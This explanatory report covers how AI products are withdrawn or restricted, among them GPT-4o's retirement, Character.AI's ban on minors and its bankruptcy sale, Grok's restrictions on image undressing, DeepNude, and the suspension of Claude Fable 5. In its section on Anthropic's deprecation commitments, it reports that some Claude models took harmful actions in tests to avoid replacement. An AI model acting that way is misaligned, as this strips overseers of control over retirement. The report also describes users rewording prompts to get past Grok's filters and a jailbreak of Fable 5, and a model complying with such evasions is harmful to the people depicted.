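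*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) studied the change as a natural experiment. The researchers proposed that a sudden shift in behaviour, especially in intimate conversations, makes users feel that their companion is no longer the same individual, which they called "identity discontinuity". They found that users did perceive this discontinuity, and that perceiving it predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the altered companion. Further experiments supported the same pattern.

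The natural experiment has two weaknesses. Replika removed the feature worldwide, which left no comparable group of users who still had it. The company may also have adjusted its filters several times after the first update, so users may not have been reacting to a single change. The experiments help with the lack of a comparison group, but people imagining a loss in a study may react differently from people who have suffered one.

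Unlike Replika, GPT-4o was sold as a general assistant, and most of the posts in the 1,482-post sample expressed no attachment to it as a companion. The studies of the GPT-4o protest also rely on online posts, which do not show whether anyone's health got worse. People who post about a removal are more upset than the average user. The research therefore gives good reason to think that sudden removal distresses some attached users, but no reliable estimate of how many it harms or how badly.

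This uncertainty matters most when a model is both hazardous and loved. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that a chatbot should be more careful with life advice, but that someone who already relies on it may suffer if that advice disappears without warning. Withdrawing the model gradually spares that person a shock but exposes the people it is harming for longer. Companies can reduce this conflict by warning users early, pointing them to other support, and closing the model to new users first.

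### What happens to retired weights

A provider can retire a model without deleting its weights. GPT-4o's weights remained in use after February 2026 because developers could still access the model. OpenAI also tells developers that they may sometimes be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's official shutdown date. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI did not promise to keep the weights or to destroy them.

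Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

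Anthropic gives four reasons for wanting to soften retirement:

- Safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse. Anthropic hopes that a less final retirement will make this less likely.
- Users. Some people value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Research. Scientists can learn from comparing old models with new ones.
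- The welfare of the models. Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason, because nobody knows whether a model has experiences that matter morally.

The safety reason would be the most important if it were correct, but Anthropic's post contains no test of whether the promise changes how models behave. The reasons about users and research are stronger. However, stored weights don't help users or researchers until somebody runs them, and Anthropic says the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

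Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement and asked for more guidance for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page for users moving between models.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose the model and developers can request access. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models, although it says in *Model deprecations* that it hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

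A company that keeps a model's weights can reverse its retirement. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's return one day after removing it, which it could not have done if it had deleted the model. Keeping the weights of a hazardous model is a risk, because the company may bring the model back under commercial pressure or thieves may steal the files. Deletion, which regulators have imposed on some other companies, would remove both risks. But then neither the plaintiffs suing over GPT-4o nor OpenAI, in its own defence, could run the model to test how it responds to people in distress.

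## Character.AI: from a ban on minors to a bankruptcy sale

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o and move its users to newer models, but Character.AI, a much smaller company, depended on a single app in which people talk to AI characters. In November 2025 it stopped minors from chatting freely with the characters. Less than a year later it filed for bankruptcy. By December 2026 it was trying to sell the app, its models and adult users' chat histories to a firm less than three weeks old.

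Users make most of the characters. They choose a name, personality, voice and greeting, and can publish the character for others to talk to, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Character.AI hosts the service, so it can remove a character or block an account at any time.

### The alleged harm

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with characters on the app. Garcia argued that these conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and she also sued the company's founders and Google (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, but the judge let it proceed.

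Shortly after Garcia sued, Harrison Dupré's publication, Futurism, found many characters devoted to suicide on a service that the company said was safe for users aged 13 and over. The characters' creators often described them as skilled in suicide prevention, but the conversations romanticised suicide. One character discouraged the reporters from calling a crisis hotline. Futurism's tests are good evidence of what a teenager could find on the app, but they can't show how many teenagers found it or how it affected them.

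After the families sued, state governments did too. Kentucky sued in January 2026, alleging that the chatbots had led children into self-harm. Pennsylvania sued in May, alleging that a chatbot had posed as a psychiatrist and given a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Texas investigated how the company presented its chatbots as mental health support.

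Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the families' lawsuits, so no court will decide in those cases whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

Google was involved because of its 2024 deal for Character.AI's technology and founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas. Character.AI kept the app, the users and the legal risk, but stopped trying to build ever more powerful models. Its next chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that it relied more than ever on open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, according to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*.

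Shutting down Character.AI would not remove the basic capability, because anybody can download Llama and instruct it to play a character. But a 14-year-old is much more likely to open a popular app full of ready-made characters than to set up a model at home, so closing the app would probably reduce the hazard for children, at least until they found a similar one.

### The ban on open-ended chat

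Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. The app remained available and minors could keep their accounts, so the company restricted the product rather than withdrawing it.

In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This reason is broader than Futurism's findings, which concerned harmful characters that better moderation could have removed. If open-ended chat is itself dangerous, better filters will not eliminate the danger, and vulnerable adults may be at risk too, but the company left their access unchanged.

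During the transition, the company at first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit before the cut-off, according to Fortune (2025). This gave attached users some time to adjust, unlike the overnight changes that upset users of Replika and GPT-4o.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, praised the decision. He told Bloomberg Government that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way. Others doubted that the decision would work, according to the article's headline, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

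### How the company determined age

The ban depended on knowing who was under 18. Users entered their own date of birth when they signed up, and around the time of the ban Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that they could easily lie about it. Character.AI therefore also estimated age from behaviour, such as the type of character users chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

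For stronger proof, the company used Persona, a firm that checks identities. Persona asked for a selfie, and for an identity document only if the selfie check failed. Character.AI said it never saw the documents.

PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that on the day of the cut-off these checks were available only in the United States, and not yet to every user there. The company gave no date for other countries, where it had to rely on declared birthdays and its own age estimates.

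The company never asked some American adults to verify their age, probably because its system had already classified them as adults. The system mistook other adults for minors, and they had to ask customer support to correct the error. Any system that estimates age faces a trade-off, because requiring stronger evidence before flagging someone as a minor locks out fewer adults but lets more minors through.

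Minors who lost open-ended chat could still use other parts of the app. Character.AI promised them ways to create videos, stories and streams with characters. They could also generate images, with some safety limits, and reread their old chats. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also told parents that teenagers could still use features other than open-ended chat.

SiliconANGLE expected about 10% of the app's 20 million users to leave because of the ban. That probably overstates the effect, since minors could stay for other features and some could pass as adults. The Kentucky Attorney General argued in a complaint that the change was not a complete ban and that the company lacked effective age verification to keep out children under 13. These are allegations, and they don't measure how many minors continued to chat.

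The bankruptcy case later revealed that, about a year after the ban, Character.AI had more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a registered age under 18. The company had therefore kept many minors' accounts, along with their chat histories, though the figure does not show whether these minors could still use open-ended chat. It also excludes children who had registered as adults with a false birthday.

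### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells its assets. The company estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each.

The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, while its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* (2026). Computing alone therefore cost an average of about $7 million a month, more than the company's revenue in its best month.

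Character.AI also blamed lawsuits, investigations and the loss of its founders. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, but the ban on minors was probably not the main cause, because revenue peaked nine months after the ban took effect.

Character.AI warned that it would wind down its platform if it found no buyer to keep running it, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). That would have ended access for adults and minors everywhere, which none of the lawsuits had achieved. As with Sora, the reason would have been a lack of money rather than a finding that the product was too dangerous.

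### The auction

The company sold its assets in two parts. For each, it chose a "stalking horse", a bidder whose opening offer sets the minimum price for an auction. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's technology. The licence is non-exclusive, so the buyer of the platform can use the same technology.

The opening bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company registered in Delaware on 13 November, the day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over certain obligations. Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the firm's backer secret, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). A court filing later disclosed that the backer was an affiliate of the investment firm Octave, and the judge then said he would accept the opening bid, according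 to Russ's *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA. Character.AI valued the whole bid, including other benefits, at more than $32 million. Smirks and Pangs would get the brand, the website, the mobile apps and the AI models. Disney won its licence and certain of Character.AI's legal claims for $20 million. A third company, Immersive Holdings, would be entitled to buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs fell through.

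Both sales still need the judge's approval, and he scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. On 3 December the state attorneys general and the privacy watchdog in the case asked him to postpone it by seven days, according to Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*. Character.AI hopes to complete both sales around 31 December.

### The dispute over users' chats

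In late November, a coalition of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the platform sale, mainly because of the chat histories. Some contain sexual conversations between characters and children. In others, users told chatbots posing as therapists about eating disorders or thoughts of suicide. The company stores each chat with the user's profile and IP address, and with a risk score if it has flagged the user.

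The attorneys general raised these objections, among others, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026):

- The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data.
- It could later transfer the chats to an affiliate or another buyer without notifying users or the authorities.
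- Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures and legal risks that it had not disclosed to the court.
- The company had promised users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

They asked the judge to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and impose conditions to protect users. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said nothing would stop the buyer from selling the information again (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

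In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, Character.AI (2026) denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also promised that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, would go to Smirks and Pangs.

The company has a reasonable argument for keeping users' chat histories in a sale. Without them, a companion app would lose much of its value to users, and erasing them all could distress some of the people the erasure was meant to protect. The company's privacy policy also allowed it to disclose data, including chats, when selling itself or its assets, though users who read only the promise not to sell their information would probably not have expected this.

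The promise about minors meets one of the states' central demands, but the company can apply it only to users it knows are minors. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult undetected, the account would presumably transfer with the adult ones. Character.AI also didn't explain how it would treat people who chatted as children and have since turned 18. They may now count as adults, although their old chats are among those the states most want to protect.

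The company answered the objections about adults less well. It described the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but did not say the contract required the buyer to honour deletion requests or barred it from reselling data. The states based their objections on the opening bid, so the final contract may be stricter. But unless Smirks and Pangs is legally bound to protect the data, users have to trust a firm with no record of running a service.

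The dispute also affects people outside the United States, who are not counted in the figure of 21 million accounts. Developing economies account for 55% of the app's downloads, according to Infobae (2026). Anita Gurumurthy, who heads the Indian organisation IT for Change, proposed that Indian law require notice before such a transfer, so that users can delete their data first. When it filed for bankruptcy, Character.AI reminded users that they could delete their accounts or export their data, but people who had stopped using the app may never have seen the reminder.

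### What a bankruptcy court can require

Bankruptcy judges have more power over personal data than over the safety of a product. Under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, a company whose privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data can sell that data only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves it after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman, holding a hearing and considering the circumstances. The court can't give that approval if somebody shows that the sale would break another law.

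The US Trustee's Office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, said in October that the judge had to appoint an ombudsman (Geoghegan, 2026, *Watchdog Seeks Privacy Guardian In Character.AI Ch. 11 Sale*). The judge agreed in November but gave the ombudsman the narrower role that Character.AI had proposed, instead of the broader one the states wanted (Sullivan, 2026, *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*). An ombudsman advises the court and cannot block the sale.

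The attorneys general also relied on a federal law, Section 959(b) of Title 28, which requires a bankrupt company to follow state law while it manages its property. *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026) reports their argument that Character.AI could not transfer the platform without the safeguards that state consumer protection and chatbot laws require. Section 959(b) plainly applies to Character.AI while it runs the app in bankruptcy. It is less clear how far the law would allow the judge to impose safety conditions on the next owner.

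A bankruptcy judge can reject a sale, demand more disclosure, or approve the sale with conditions. The disclosure of Octave's role before the judge accepted the opening bid shows that this power matters. But the judge mainly considers whether the company has a sound business reason for the sale, ran a fair process and got a good price for its creditors. The judge does not test whether a chatbot handles suicidal users safely, and has no staff to monitor the chatbot after the sale closes.

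Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the judge agrees, people with claims over past harm will generally have to seek payment from what remains of the old company rather than the buyer. This makes the assets more valuable, which helps creditors, but it also frees the buyer from much of the financial liability for the product's past.

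A free and clear sale does not release the buyer from liability for harm it causes later. Smirks and Pangs would have to obey the same laws as any other chatbot company, and states could sue it if it broke them. Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026) reports that chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a day after the sale is scheduled to close. Those laws will probably do more to control the hazard than anything in the sale order.

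The judge also refused to approve liability releases that Disney and former Character.AI employees had negotiated, though he may consider them separately later, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. For now, the bankruptcy has not shielded them from claims.

### What the buyer would inherit

Selling a hazardous product transfers control of it and leaves the hazard in place. This makes divestment a weak safety measure, whether a company sells its whole product or only a stake in one, as Microsoft did in 2020 with the facial recognition company AnyVision. In Character.AI's case the assets and the people would also go to different companies:

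| Part of Character.AI | Where it went or would go |
|---|---|
| Founders | Google, in 2024 |
| Most of the staff, including the former chief executive | Disney |
| Licence to some AI technology and safety systems | Disney, while the platform's owner can still use them |
| Brand, apps and AI models | Smirks and Pangs |
| Adults' accounts and chats | Smirks and Pangs |
| Minors' accounts and chats | Not to Smirks and Pangs; their fate is unclear |

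Disney hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expects to pay them a total of $180 million over three years, nine times the price of its licence. Attorneys general argued that the hiring had put other bidders at a disadvantage. It may also make the app harder to run safely, because the buyer may get few of the moderators and engineers who had spent two years learning how its characters fail. The opening bid required the buyer to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer.

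The new owner could still improve the app by bringing in experienced staff, removing dangerous characters and keeping the ban on minors, and it would not have to defend the previous management's decisions. However, it would take over a business that was losing roughly a third of the cash purchase price every month. Some of those losses will end because staff have left, but the computing bills will remain if people keep chatting as much. Users spend an average of two hours a day on the app, according to Infobae. An owner who needs more revenue from advertising and subscriptions has little financial reason to reduce that time.

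It is also unclear what will happen to the minors' chats that the buyer doesn't receive, since Character.AI did not say in its auction statement whether it would delete them. As with a retired model's weights, deleting the chats would prevent a leak but could destroy evidence for lawsuits.

### Chinese rules and Apple's removal of Talkie

Regulators and app stores can also restrict companion apps in other ways. New Chinese rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had moved to disable human-like custom agents shortly before the rules took effect. These agents are chatbots whose personalities are chosen by users.

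ByteDance and Alibaba removed a feature, while Character.AI excluded minors. Removing a feature for everyone avoids having to determine users' ages, because a child can't get access by giving a false birthday. However, adults who used their agents harmlessly also lose them. ByteDance and Alibaba have large businesses outside companion chatbots and could do without the feature, but Character.AI built its whole app on characters that users create.

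When Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, it risked losing them to a less cautious app, a problem O'Brien and colleagues had described for any firm that acts alone. A national rule reduces that risk because it also applies to competitors, provided the regulator enforces it against small apps as well as famous ones.

In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a companion app made by the Chinese company MiniMax, from its App Store. Apple can cut a developer off from many new customers this way without a court order or the developer's consent. But removal does not normally delete the app from phones that already have it, and those copies can keep working as long as the developer's servers support them. Ending existing users' conversations therefore takes the developer's cooperation or an order against the developer.

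## Grok image editing: restricting one feature under regulators' pressure

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began using the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes Grok and offers it inside his social network X, through its own website and app, and through an API. As regulators and governments put pressure on them, X and xAI restricted Grok's image editing step by step but kept the chatbot available. When X restricted image editing in January 2026, it had a similar problem to Apple's when it removed Talkie from its store, which closed one route into the app and left others open.

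### What users made, and how much of it

In the last days of December, X let users alter photos posted by others with a short instruction to Grok. Storyboard18, an Indian trade site, gives "put her in a bikini" as an example. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users edited photos of children to undress them, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them suffering physical harm. A user could make the request in a public reply to the original post, and Grok posted the result in the same thread, where the person in the photo and their followers could see it.

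The research group AI Forensics published an early estimate of how common such images were. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the group, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and used Google's Gemini model to classify the images. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Gemini also identified more than 350 public figures, about a third of them politicians.

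These percentages don't give a total. "Minimal attire" also covers images that nobody would object to, and software can easily misclassify a 19-year-old as 17, or the reverse.

Vergnolle writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is an estimate, not a minimum. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which examined a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to everything Grok had posted over 11 days. The group was counting sexualised images of children, some of which a court might not class as abuse material. By the same method, it estimated about 3 million sexualised images in all.

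xAI had few people to prevent this. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. She concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. A small team doesn't prove intent, but xAI had also promoted a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, so it had at least chosen to enter an area that needed more safeguards than usual.

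### The restrictions and the pressure before each one

Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. In the same week the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to send image requests to the Grok account.

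Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia did so on 11 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, the California attorney general opened an investigation into xAI, and X announced much broader restrictions a few hours later.

| Restriction | Pressure shortly before | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January: only paying users can request images from the Grok account in public replies | Ofcom's deadline, the Commission's order | Editing by free users elsewhere on X and in the separate Grok app |
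| 14 January: the Grok account stops editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, investigations by Ofcom and California | The edit button on X, as tests the next day showed |
| 14 January: X blocks images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where they are illegal | The same | Users in countries where such images are legal |
| January: xAI restricts images of real people in revealing clothing on standalone Grok | Talks with Ofcom | Pornographic images that do not show real people |
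| By October: xAI blocks pornographic images and sexually explicit companion chats for UK users of standalone Grok | Further talks with Ofcom | The same material outside the UK |

The timing suggests that official pressure worked, but several authorities acted within the same few days, so it can't show which one mattered most. There is better evidence of what led to the restrictions on standalone Grok, which Ofcom attributes to its own contacts with the company. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks, after the company assured them about its safeguards.

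Limiting a feature to subscribers is what O'Brien and colleagues would call a user-based restriction. It can deter abuse, because paying users leave billing details that investigators may be able to trace. But subscribers can still use the feature to undress people in images, and the company earns money from their subscriptions.

Users may be able to evade the block by country, because a service usually infers a user's country from their IP address, which a virtual private network can disguise. The block also depends on the user's location, so, as The Media Leader pointed out, a paying user in a country where such images are legal could still make one of somebody who lives where they are illegal.

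### Tests of the restrictions

TechSpot found that the first restriction only stopped free users from editing images by asking the Grok account in a public reply. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by holding a finger on a picture in the X app, and the separate Grok app had not changed. The restriction made new images less visible on X but hardly reduced anyone's ability to make them.

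According to the German broadcaster DW, X said that the measures of 14 January applied to everyone, including subscribers. That day, Musk invited users to try to break Grok's image moderation. On the afternoon of 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still open an image on X, press the edit button and type an instruction. Staff at The Verge could still use Grok to undress people in images and to put Musk in a bikini.

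Users had also got past filters by rewording their requests. The Media Leader reported that when Grok refused to show people covered in semen, users asked for "doughnut glaze" instead. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

Journalists' tests show that a restriction can fail, but not how often it does. X may have substantially cut the number of abusive images on 14 January and still failed every one of these tests.

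### Why each channel needs its own lock

The same image model can serve a public account, an edit button, a website, an app and an API. A company can restrict all of these channels at once by training the model to refuse certain requests or by filtering every picture it produces. It can also restrict a single channel, for example by telling the Grok account to ignore certain replies. X's first restriction was of this second kind. Restricting one channel is quicker to build and less likely to disrupt legitimate uses, but users can get around it by switching to another channel.

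An API is harder to police than an app because other companies build products on it, and xAI doesn't control what those products show or who can use them. X's announcement of the country block covered the Grok account and Grok in X, but not the API or the standalone app. Because Grok runs on xAI's servers, a filter there can still cover API customers.

British law also treats X and standalone Grok differently. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services and publishers of pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it could therefore investigate images posted on X, but not the creation of illegal images in standalone Grok. An image that a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the internet, generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic or other users can see it. xAI restricted standalone Grok even though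 Ofcom could not have penalised xAI for the creation of those images.

A similar gap arose under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. X had filed three such reports. None assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If a platform can decide for itself that a built-in chatbot is a separate product, the yearly assessment could miss the features most likely to cause harm.

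### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom's case was still open on 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints about such content. It had dropped the questions about protecting children from pornography for the time being, because X had fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see age-restricted material. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and hear X's reply before making a final one. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

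The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, and had not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they had proper safeguards against manipulated images. California's attorney general followed his announcement with a letter on 16 January ordering xAI to stop.

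X made its main changes within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, well before any of these investigations could reach a decision. The threat of a penalty can therefore lead a company to restrict a feature long before any penalty is imposed. The investigations matter more for whether the restrictions last, because a company that never faces a finding can relax them once attention moves elsewhere.

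### The EU ban of 2 December 2026

The EU responded to the episode by amending its AI Act. From 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, put into service or use in the EU an AI system that generates sexual or intimate material of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) describes three things that the ban covers:

- Systems designed to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people who have not consented, or to make child abuse material.
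- Services without sufficient protection against such misuse.
- Deliberate use of AI for these purposes.

The second of these matters most for Grok because it covers general image generators as well as apps sold for undressing people. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they place a system on the EU market. The duty falls on the maker of the AI system, whether or not the system is part of a social network. The ban doesn't cover lawful nudity.

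National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so for now providers must judge for themselves which safeguards are adequate.

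Specialised sites seem to have done little before the deadline. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to figures from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Those sites might have added safeguards, but doing so would leave a site built to undress people with little to offer. Grok's main restrictions date from January, months before legislators approved the ban in May, so the ban can't have caused them.

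Enforcement also started slowly. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national regulators that the AI Act requires, and 11 other countries had only temporary arrangements. On the first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of undressing apps. Going through these companies is probably the quickest way to reach a site run from outside Europe, because its operator may ignore a fine but still needs customers to find the site.

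Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new rule when it had yet to enforce the old one against X. Her objection is strong for X, which already had a duty to assess and reduce such risks, but weaker for small undressing sites, which the duties on very large platforms don't directly cover. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, wanted to prohibit the technology itself instead of reprimanding platforms. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to push large companies towards better protection.

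### DeepNude: a withdrawal that came too late

Unlike Grok, DeepNude was a program that people downloaded. It ran on Windows and Linux and turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The technology site Motherboard reported on it on 26 June 2019, and the program's anonymous creator withdrew it the next day, saying that people were too likely to misuse it. He told existing customers that they no longer had permission to use it, but admitted that some copies would circulate.

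DeepNude's withdrawal was much faster and more complete than anything X did with Grok, but it achieved less. Customers' copies kept working because the program ran entirely on their own machines. Within about a week, people were sharing it through forums, chat groups and download links, and some offered modified versions. The code-hosting site GitHub deleted copies users uploaded there, but this did not affect copies elsewhere. The withdrawal did not last either. The security firm Deeptrace reported that the creators sold DeepNude to an anonymous buyer for $30,000 in July 2019.

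In 2020 the same firm, by then called Sensity, investigated a bot on the messaging app Telegram that it believed ran on an open-source version of DeepNude. Users sent the bot a photograph and received a fake nude without installing anything. By the end of July, users had publicly shared such images of more than 100,000 women. Telegram could shut down a bot like this, but anyone who still had the program's files could start another.

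## Claude Fable 5: a model suspended by government order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. The order forced Anthropic to end all use of Fable 5. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could do this in one evening, whereas the creator of DeepNude could not stop people from using the copies he had sold. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

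Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to approved organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Fable 5 had much stricter safeguards against hacking, and anyone could use it. The main dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

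| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic gives it to approved partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic shuts it down for everyone | Anthropic shuts it down for everyone |
| 26 June | Still unavailable | The government approves its return to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | The government lifts the controls |
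| 1 July | Anthropic restores access worldwide | Access returns, with wider partner access still under discussion |

### The shutdown on 12 June

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had been testing Fable 5, and its researchers found a jailbreak, a technique for getting round the model's cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day.

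The programmer Simon Willison recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. In the log he published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), the model was still answering shortly before 9:58 pm. At 9:59 the script received an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic had taken more than four and a half hours to act on the letter, but for Willison the change itself happened within about a minute.

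O'Brien and colleagues recommend moving customers back to an older model as a fallback. Fable 5 is also a better precedent than their examples, Tay and Galactica, because businesses had begun to build on it. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* quotes Michael Semick, a Seattle entrepreneur who was using it to write software for his start-up. He expected the loss to slow his business but not stop it. But after only three days, few customers can have relied on it as heavily as some users relied on GPT-4o.

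### Why an order about foreign nationals affected everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States may have made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

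To keep the models running for Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the legal status of every user. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Blocking foreign countries by IP address, as X did with Grok, would not have stopped foreigners in the United States from using the models.

Checking users at login would not have been enough either. Many businesses connect Claude to their own software through its API, so a foreign employee can use the model without an Anthropic account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for such indirect access in internal tools and automated agents.

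Restoring Mythos 5 on 26 June was much easier, because Anthropic had to give access only to US organisations that the government had approved. An allowlist suits a small programme like Glasswing, but it could not have worked for a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

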